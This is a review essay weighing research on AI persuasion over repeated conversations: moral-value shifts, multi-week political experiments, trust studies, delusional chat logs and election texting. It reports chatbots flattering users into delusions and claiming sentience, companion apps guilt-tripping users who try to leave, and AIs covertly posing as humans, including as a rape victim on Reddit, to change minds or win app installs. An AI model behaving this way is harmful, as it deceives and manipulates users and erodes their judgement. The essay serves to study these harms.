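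*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports no such fading after two weeks. On a 9-point scale, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral they found actions such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of actions a participant had rated above 5 and a stricter view of those rated below 5. Participants also discussed other actions with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

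| Chatbot's aim | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| No moral argument | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The averages in the last row come from the 26 people who also had the stricter kind of conversation. The paper describes the effects as strengthening over time, but the differences between the second and third ratings could easily be due to chance.

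The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, but people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway. Some of the change may therefore not have come from persuasion. The ratings in the comparison condition averaged close to the middle, so they had less room to move towards it. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a larger study should compare actions with the same initial ratings. Until then, the much larger political studies are a better guide to how long these effects last.

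### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to argue for hundreds of turns, but they could have two AI systems do so, with one as the target. The results might look like evidence that persistence works. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a set of medical questions. When it answered correctly, they told it that it was wrong and repeated the same objection for ten rounds.

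Simple disagreement made the model change its answer at least once in 22.7% of cases, and the first change came, on average, between the fourth and fifth rounds. The model soon reversed many of these changes. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, the model changed less often, in 16.0% of cases, but was more likely to keep its new answer. By the tenth round, its accuracy on questions it had originally answered correctly had fallen to 84.1%.

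This resembles a person slowly giving in, but the cause must be different, since a language model does not get tired or want to leave. Models often go along with users' beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy, and each repetition adds another disagreement to the text the model is responding to. Even so, giving reasons had more effect than repetition. A single message with a plausible but invented medical explanation overturned 31.2% of GPT-4o's correct answers.

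The Intercept reports a less formal test by Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, who used the Reid technique to accuse ChatGPT of hacking into his email. Threats and bargaining failed. He then claimed that someone at OpenAI had found a flaw that made the hacking possible, and ChatGPT eventually accepted a confession he proposed. Saul Kassin, who helped devise the computer-crash experiment, said that ChatGPT does not suffer from stress, fatigue or lack of sleep, and asked who would not be vulnerable if ChatGPT could confess falsely.

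But a system without those weaknesses may have others that people lack. ChatGPT could not check the claim about OpenAI, and it had nothing to lose by confessing. The statement it accepted, that OpenAI's investigation had reached a certain conclusion, is also a weaker admission than "I did it".

Moore and colleagues show how misleading simulated targets can be. They had ordinary language models play people with particular opinions, then tested them with a persuader that only repeated one sentence, saying either that the proposition was true or that it was false. On average, this moved the simulated people more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition alone raised the simulated person's belief from about 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%.

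The researchers also built a simulator that keeps track of several connected beliefs and updates them according to the rules of probability. Its beliefs changed less in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5's arguments. Another AI rated its conversations about as humanlike as those of real participants, but it predicted individual people's beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary models did. The simulators differed in how they responded to bare repetition, but the experiment doesn't establish how people would respond, because the repeated-sentence persuader was never tested on a real person.

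## Experiments with AI conversations over days and weeks

People often return to a chatbot after leaving it, so it can keep trying to persuade them over many conversations. Being free to leave therefore protects them less than it does in a ten-minute experiment. Two longer experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, a chatbot argued against people's political views for eight weeks and barely changed those views. In the other, people chatted with an AI for seven days, and nearly half of them then did what it asked.

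### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without saying so. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

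| Treatment | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a two-answer policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The single open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of quiet arguments. If the three groups were about equal in size, a difference as small as 0.034 could easily be due to chance. The true effect of the quiet arguments is unlikely to exceed about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

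Kalla's result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can persuade people by bringing up a claim in passing, but it doesn't rule it out. A false assumption slipped into a travel plan might not give people something to object to, the way an argument against their opinion does.

### How often the subject came up

The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, so its persuasion was less persistent than the eight-week length suggests. People who use a chatbot for recipes or spreadsheets probably say little to it about any one economic policy. The average effect covers everyone in the group, including anyone who never discussed the policy and so never saw an argument about it.

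The table below shows how much this matters. The shares in the first column are invented, and the calculation assumes that the chatbot had no effect on people who never discussed the policy.

| Share of people who discussed the policy | Average effect on those people |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 standard deviations |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

The average alone doesn't show whether the effect was small because few people discussed the policy with the chatbot or because the quiet arguments barely worked. If only one person in ten discussed it, the quiet arguments worked about as well on those people as the open conversation did. If everyone discussed it every week, the chatbot kept arguing for two months with almost no effect.

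Timing may also have favoured the open conversation. It came after the weeks of ordinary use, whereas some of the quiet arguments could have been many weeks old by the end of the experiment. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about two-fifths of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the effect of the quiet arguments.

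The open conversation's advantage more likely came from its focus than from its openness. It was about the policy from beginning to end, so it had room for many more facts and arguments than a chatbot could fit into an answer about something else. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues, chosen because chatbots had already proved persuasive on them, and found that telling people about the AI's persuasive aim made it less persuasive. Costello and colleagues found no clear effect when they gave a similar warning to people who believed conspiracy theories, but their estimate allowed for a loss of up to about six points out of 100, so the two results are compatible, and neither suggests that openness helps a persuader.

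Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This argument applies well to people who never discuss politics with a chatbot, but it is weaker for those who ask one how to vote, as some Americans did before the 2026 midterms, because they start the conversation themselves.

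Being able to change the subject protects people in much the same way as being able to leave, and it is even easier to do. A user who is tired of hearing about tax can ask for a soup recipe without giving up the chatbot or being rude to anyone, whereas a suspect in an interrogation room can't change the subject for long.

### A week with a partner people took for human

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied whether an AI could win the kind of trust that romance scams depend on. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its wider networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other an AI, but the volunteers thought both were people. The conversations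 were friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 22 people in the final analysis, ten (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. The volunteers also rated the AI higher on emotional trust and on how connected they felt to it. They rated it higher on reliability too, but that difference could be due to chance.

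The numbers are so small that the difference in installations is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Every volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who followed the human's suggestion also followed the AI's, six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's, which would be unlikely by chance. If even one of the four installed only the human's app, the difference would not be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test.

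Ten of the 32 people who enrolled had also dropped out, because of the time it took or a lack of interest. People who found their new friends dull had less reason to stay, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to do a friend a favour. If everyone who dropped out were counted as refusing, the rates would fall to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

The AI and the human also made different requests. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, each with a different pretext. Some people who would try a productivity app have no interest in puzzles. Gressel and colleagues could have dealt with this by swapping the apps for half of the volunteers.

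The human partners were also recruits from the lead researcher's university, who had six hours of training and took part as one of their ordinary work duties. Real scammers may have months of practice, and many are trafficking victims who may desperately need to succeed. The comparison shows that an AI can do better than briefly trained staff but leaves open whether it can do better than a professional.

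The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. This could be a result of their trust in it, a cause of that trust, or both. One volunteer described the AI as pleasant company and "almost addictive", and another called it a very good listener. The human partner may have made a worse impression because the volunteers were talking to both at once and could see which one showed more interest in them.

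Some volunteers briefly suspected that the AI was not human, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of these decided it was human after all. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since clues that people had explained away looked obvious once they knew about the AI. Some volunteers may also have kept their doubts but not thought them worth a quarrel with someone they liked.

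### What the seven days contributed

Both partners in this experiment spent the week making friends with participants and made their request only at the end, so the result is not evidence that a week of persistence wears people down. The experiment also had no group that got the request on the first day, so the effect of the week itself is unknown. If four in ten people would install a productivity app for a pleasant stranger after fifteen minutes, the other six days added little.

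Installing a free app on a friend's advice is also reasonable. It counts as compliance, but nothing suggests that the ten people acted against their own judgement. Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% figure does not predict how many people would hand over money.

More troublingly, the volunteers were reasoning from a false belief about who was advising them. A week of friendly conversation had given them a lot of apparent evidence that their partner was a caring person with a job and a family. Like Peter Reilly, who trusted what the police told him about his polygraph, they could have drawn sensible conclusions from what they had been led to think. Deceiving them was manipulation, however gentle the conversation was.

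The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Kalla measured whether people changed their minds about a policy on which they already had a view, while Gressel and colleagues measured whether people would do a small favour for a friend. Someone could easily do the favour without changing any of their opinions.

### Closeness over five days

A much larger experiment recorded how people's feelings about a chatbot changed from day to day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and others recruited online to talk with a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days.

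The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained friendships. People knew they were talking to an AI, and it was not trying to persuade them of anything.

Researchers at Google DeepMind randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One kept no information from earlier sessions, one received summaries of the person's previous conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The analysis covered 992 people who completed all five sessions.

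The table gives the average change per session, in points on the rating scales, for people whose chatbot kept no information about them:

| Rating | Change per session |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 |
| Its competence | +0.14 |
| Its usefulness | +0.14 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | +0.11 |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 |
| Appropriateness of its replies | 0.00 |

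Closeness rose by about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth, from a little under 4. It rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so a chatbot does not need to remember someone for them to feel closer to it. People also came to think the chatbot more competent, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat, so they did not become more positive about everything.

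The number of personal disclosures in people's messages also rose over the days in every group, and it rose faster when the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. People in that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did, so they may not have noticed how much they were disclosing. These disclosures could help a persuader find out what someone cares about or fears, but they may not make arguments much more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues point out that tailoring arguments to a person's details added only a little to their effect in the 2025 study of political persuasion.

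After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon provokes reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom. That might explain the result for the version with a questionnaire profile, but it doesn't easily explain the result for the version with a memory, which was empty on the first day. The researchers note that both versions had instructions about personalising their replies, which may have made their advice less appealing. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, fastest among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile.

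The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it is hard to know how much of the growth came from the conversations. When people answer the same questions five days in a row, their scores may rise as they get used to the study. The topic also changed each day, and some topics lead to more intimate talk than others. About 10% of those who finished the first session did not finish the fifth, and people who disliked the chatbot were probably more likely to leave.

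### Changes that nobody argued for

By the end of the week, people were also more inclined to say that it is acceptable to turn to chatbots for advice, care and friendship. The largest change, 0.74 points, was in how acceptable they found sharing intimate information with an AI. If the conversations caused these changes, five days of ordinary use altered people's views about AI even though the chatbot had not argued for any of this, perhaps because they had used a chatbot this way every day and found it harmless.

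In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its use of stored facts made it seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person, but they made this guess after seeing the results.

It matters if people become less comfortable asking others for advice, because other people are often the ones who notice that someone is being misled. Feeling slightly less comfortable asking a friend is far less isolating than the solitary confinement of the Icelandic suspects, and the study did not track whether participants then asked their friends less often. But a chatbot that became someone's preferred adviser could reduce their contact with other opinions without confining them.

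Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. At the end of the last session, the AI proposed unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and people believed their bonus depended partly on picking out the plausible ones. Those who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did, though people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones. This is mildly reassuring about personalisation, but everyone took the test after five days of conversation, so it can't show whether those five days had made people less critical.

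### Four weekly arguments about one topic

None of these experiments had people return repeatedly to the same disagreement, but *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer. In spring 2025, Italian adults each discussed one topic with the same AI model in four weekly sessions of exactly ten turns. The topic was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics.

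The researchers designed the conversations to produce real arguments. A person's first message had to be at least 50 words long, and cards on the screen encouraged people to ask for more detail, offer counterarguments and question how certain the AI was. The AI had to point out fallacies in the opening message and never let the person change the subject. This removed an easy way to avoid the argument that users had in Kalla's experiment. The design also makes the conversations a better model of persistence than the political experiments in which people typed about ten words a turn.

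After each session, people rated from 0 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how well their original arguments had held up. They also said how human the AI seemed and how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity related to the topic.

The published data cover 770 people and 3,080 conversations, enough to compare several accounts of how persistence affects people. If most of the persuasion happens in one good conversation, the reported change should be largest in the first week and then shrink. If resistance wears out, the change should grow, and people's counterarguments might become shorter or less frequent. If people get annoyed, they should report in later weeks that their original arguments were holding up better. The transcripts could also help separate the effect of new arguments from that of repetition, by showing whether the AI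 was still making new points in the fourth week.

Even a clear trend would be hard to attribute to the AI, because everyone talked to it and there is no comparison group to show how opinions would have changed over a month anyway. The AI's task was to criticise people's reasoning, not to move them towards a set position, and someone who reports a large change might have moved in either direction. People can also exaggerate a change to be agreeable or deny one to appear consistent.

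A more serious problem is that only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions. Some of the others probably forgot or had technical problems, but some may have left because they were tired of being contradicted. Those who stayed would then be the people who minded least, and they might be easier to persuade than those who left. The drop-outs are also informative, because a chatbot that keeps arguing in ordinary life would presumably lose users in the same way.

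The replies were also short, at about 100 words each. Ten replies a week for four weeks come to about 4,000 words, only about twice what the fastest AI in the comparison with elite debaters wrote in a single conversation. If AI is persuasive because it produces so much text so quickly, a month of these sessions is fairly little exposure.

### More trust, with little sign of more belief

The evidence that repeated sessions build trust is reasonably good. Closeness, perceived competence and willingness to take advice all rose over five days in a large sample, but the study had no comparison group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The volunteers who chatted with a supposed friend for a week also came to trust the AI more than the human, though the researchers measured trust only at the end.

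No comparable evidence shows that changes in belief build up from one session to the next. Kalla's quiet chatbot is the only one of these persuaders that argued for a set position over many weeks, and it had almost no effect on average, possibly because the subject seldom came up. Arguing openly about a single belief every day could have a larger effect, or it could drive people away.

Trust might still make a later argument more persuasive, even if it changes no opinions by itself. In Kalla's experiment, the people who had the open conversation had already used a chatbot for weeks, and their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations. In the conspiracy experiments, people had no such history with the AI and knew it would try to change their minds, and they moved by 0.46. The topics and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but weeks of ordinary use do not seem to have made people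 unusually easy to persuade.

Trust may matter more for requests than for arguments. People can judge a policy by the reasons for it, but when they decide whether to install an app, follow advice or send money, they often have little to judge by except the person asking. This is close to what Kelman called identification, in which people accept influence for the sake of a relationship. Such influence should weaken when the relationship does, so the volunteers' decision to keep or delete the app after learning who had recommended it would be more revealing than their decision to install it.

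## Evidence from chatbots in everyday use

Some people talk with a chatbot for hundreds of hours, far longer than any experiment has lasted. Their chat logs show what both sides wrote, but not what the person would have believed without the chatbot. Other evidence comes from companion apps, whose chatbots sometimes press users to stay, and from campaigns that used AI to text voters before the 2026 US midterms.

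### Conversations that ended in delusion

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) review reports of people who developed persistent false beliefs during long exchanges with chatbots. One 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness reportedly spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot. The researchers point out that a human listener would eventually get tired or irritated, while a chatbot can keep exploring a worrying idea indefinitely.

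The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the chat logs of 19 people harmed by their use of chatbots. Many belonged to a support group for such users. Some believed they had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and others that they had awakened a conscious being. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority must have been very long.

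The researchers wrote descriptions of 28 kinds of message and had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, look for them. On a sample of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. These were some of the common patterns:

| Pattern | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas great significance | 37.5% of its messages |
| Chatbot summed up what the user had said | 36.3% of its messages |
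| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of its messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of their messages |

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. That figure overstates the flattery because it includes summaries of what the user had said, which any good listener might offer. But the chatbots often went on to tell users that their ideas were unique and had enormous implications.

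This looks much more like constant agreement than like wearing someone down, since these users mostly had nothing to resist. The chatbot came closest to applying pressure when it explained away evidence against the user's theory. That would have given a user who had begun to doubt an argument for carrying on.

Constant agreement can still mislead a person who is reasoning sensibly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user thinks their theory has a 5% chance of being right, and that they take the chatbot for an expert who praises 90% of good theories and 30% of bad ones. Praise from such an expert should triple the odds. After three rounds of praise, which the user counts as separate pieces of evidence, they would be 59% sure. But if the chatbot really praises 95% of good theories and 90% of bad ones, even three independent rounds should leave them at just under 6%. The user has misjudged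 how easily the chatbot gives praise, and a longer conversation makes them more overconfident.

### Who led whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same group to work out whether users or chatbots were driving the delusions. In its statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. The strengths of influence below are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

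| Influence | Strength | Turns until half has faded |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

The chatbots therefore followed the users' lead strongly but briefly. Mehta and colleagues stress that the chatbots' influence on users lasted longer, but it was also fairly short-lived. It overtook the users' influence on the chatbots a little over two turns after a message. By then, one delusional message from a chatbot raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by only about 18%. The effect could still build up, because 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

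The chatbots' influence on themselves was the largest overall, and on average it roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot's next message would be delusional. Once a chatbot had endorsed a story, it tended to keep endorsing it, even after the user had stopped. This is a kind of persistence, though nobody seems to have designed it to persuade.

A model that included the chatbots' influence on users fitted the logs much better than one that left it out. The chatbots' messages therefore helped to predict what users wrote next, but they may not have caused it, because both sides would write more delusional messages whenever the conversation returned to the user's theory. The labelling model also used the three preceding messages to label each one, which may have made neighbouring labels agree too often.

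Neither study can show how common such spirals are, because the researchers chose logs that contained delusions. People who talk to a chatbot just as much and stay well would make a useful comparison. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which was more than half a million people when it had 800 million weekly users. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report, cautions that the automated analysis behind this estimate may affect its validity. The estimate also includes people who would have been ill without using a chatbot.

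In November 2025, two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Moore and colleagues, the allegations include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. OpenAI had already described changes to ChatGPT in August, meant to make it more empathic, point users to resources such as crisis hotlines, and send a conversation to human reviewers if a user indicated a risk of physical harm.

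### How often users hand over their judgement

A sample of ordinary conversations gives a better idea of how rare the serious cases are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. A Claude model rated the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

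The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. They called this possibility "disempowerment potential", because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message the AI had written.

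| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

The last two rows include conversations with only moderate potential for harm, so they are not subsets of the first. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

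Once again, the AI most often distorted beliefs by validating what users already thought, and it rarely made things up. Users asked whether they were right, got a yes and built on it. In most groups of similar conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In conversations about moral questions, users asked for a verdict on a partner or a colleague and seldom disputed the answer, though they disputed practical advice a little more often.

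Few of these users put up any resistance to overcome. Many asked the chatbot to decide for them, with requests such as "tell me what to do". Delegating a decision can be reasonable, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. It becomes a failure of judgement if the person would not endorse the result, and some of these users did not. People who had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives later said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

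By contrast, most users who adopted a distorted belief kept believing it, even after cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships because of it. Asking them whether they still endorsed the belief would not have revealed a problem. Users also gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, so training a chatbot to earn approval could make the problem worse.

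The true rates of harm are probably higher than those in the last two rows, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user had come back with the same question every night for a month. Persistence would matter most in cases like that.

### Pressure to stay

Companion apps are a clearer case of a chatbot that persists after someone has said no. Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, and the app can respond by trying to keep them there. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps reacted. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times for each app.

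| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Across the first five apps, the average was 37.4%. The companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, claimed to need the user or hinted that they had more to say. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the companion acted as if the user could not leave without its permission, for example by pretending to grab them. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, did none of this, so a companion does not have to behave this way. The other apps may have changed since 2025.

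The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and got either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hinted at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
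| Pretended to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complained that the user was leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claimed to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe up to 14 times more engagement when a chatbot used a tactic to keep people from leaving than when it gave an ordinary farewell. The multiple is large because people who got an ordinary farewell wrote hardly anything more. Even the best tactic kept people only 82 seconds longer on average.

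Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, but enjoyment and guilt did not explain why people stayed. Anger led people to write more messages, apparently to tell the companion off, but not to stay much longer. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, so people seem to be polite to a machine even when guilt has no detectable effect. One person offered to come back after eight in the evening, although the companion had just pretended to hold them by the arm.

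Some of the tactics could also drive users away. Another 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 when the companion claimed to need the user and 74 when it pretended to grab them. The hint, which kept people longest, averaged only 43. People hardly resented it, so companies have little reason to abandon it.

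These experiments show that pressing someone after a refusal can delay their exit, but they tested nothing more serious than whether people would send a few extra messages to a companion they had just met. The effect of the hint was the same after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Neither is long enough for a user to form an attachment that might make them feel guilty about leaving or lose something by it.

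### AI canvassers in the midterms

Political campaigns have to start the conversation themselves, because most voters never do. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how candidates in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters. The campaigns gave the chatbots approved material and instructions, and a system could hold thousands of conversations a day. Some chatbots only recorded what voters cared about, while others tried to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, used one though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". In *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Javaid (2026) reports that campaigns taught such bots to sound like the candidate.

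In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) collected what is known about the results. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. These figures measure attention rather than persuasion, since a voter who texts for an hour may be arguing with the chatbot.

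### The missing effects

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations have also done badly. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, none of which had gained a real audience.

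His explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy by giving the AI advantages that a canvasser at the door lacks. The participants have agreed to pay attention, they probably do not hold their views very strongly, and they let the AI write long, detailed messages.

The election results are weak evidence for his conclusion. Most of the spending he cites went on AI-made advertisements, which cannot answer a voter's objections, so it has little bearing on persuasion in conversation. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements.

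In any case, too few people replied to the texting campaigns for an effect on the overall vote to be visible. Even if a chatbot changed the votes of one in ten people who replied, which would be a large effect, a reply rate of 1.7% means that it would shift the vote among everyone it texted by only 0.17 percentage points, far less than the polling error. An experiment comparing all the voters who got texts with those who did not would need more than a million people in each group to detect this shift reliably. But if a campaign randomly assigned the people who reply to either a persuasive chatbot or one that only asks questions, about 400 in each group would be enough.

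Researchers have been more cautious than Tadepalli. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report on a meeting of specialists held days before the midterms and still list effectiveness among the open questions. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also considers it unsettled whether AI-assisted influence campaigns change public opinion.

The low reply rate does support part of Tadepalli's case. A Science news feature, summarised in 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), similarly reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Simon also considers attention the main obstacle, and cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful but would not transform an election. These figures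 do not refute the laboratory results, but they do limit them to the few people who take part in such a conversation.

A company would not have to win the attention of people who already use its chatbot, but Kalla found little effect when a chatbot argued quietly for eight weeks. Other campaigns may not be trying to change beliefs at all. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed two researchers who had traced invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media to Google searches. The researchers think Russian campaigns now mostly try to change what people talk about. A survey of opinions could miss this effect entirely, but changing what people talk about is different from overcoming their judgement.

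Covert persuasion is harder to rule out, since people who do not know that they are talking to an AI cannot report it. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) describes a secret experiment by researchers in Zurich, who had GPT-4o post under false identities on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and judges current AI to be between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. The experiment shows that AI can persuade strangers outside a laboratory, at least when they have asked for opposing arguments.

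## Tests of what protects people from persistent persuasion

The people on r/ChangeMyView did not know that an AI was arguing with them, so they had no reason to be on their guard. Researchers have tested whether it helps to warn people, change the AI, or change the rules of an interrogation. These tests also provide evidence about why persuasion works. For example, if warning people about an AI's motives halves its persuasive effect, part of that effect probably came from people assuming the AI had no motives.

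### A warning before the conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some people a few sentences to read before they discussed politics with an AI. The text explained that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

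Without the warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 towards the AI's position. The warning reduced this by 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, the reduction was only 2.1 points. People who were warned therefore still moved about four to six points, depending on the method.

Some of that movement was probably the usual drift of strong answers towards the middle rather than persuasion. A warning can't prevent that drift, so the warning may have removed more than half of the real persuasion.

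In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The warning therefore seems to have worked by making people generally suspicious rather than by helping them prepare replies. People who read a warning did not come to trust generative AI significantly less than the others.

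It is unclear whether the warning improved anyone's judgement. Orchinik and Rand did not compare how people responded to sound and misleading arguments, and a warning that halved the effect of both would protect people's opinions without helping people tell good reasons from bad. The conversations could also be as short as three exchanges. In a much longer one, people might forget the warning, or the AI might win back their trust by admitting that they were right to be wary.

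### Practice at resisting

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea now known as inoculation, that people could build resistance to persuasion as they do to a disease, by first meeting a weakened form of it. He tested this on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after meals. People who had seen weak objections to a belief and their refutations resisted a later attack on it better than people who had only read arguments in its favour.

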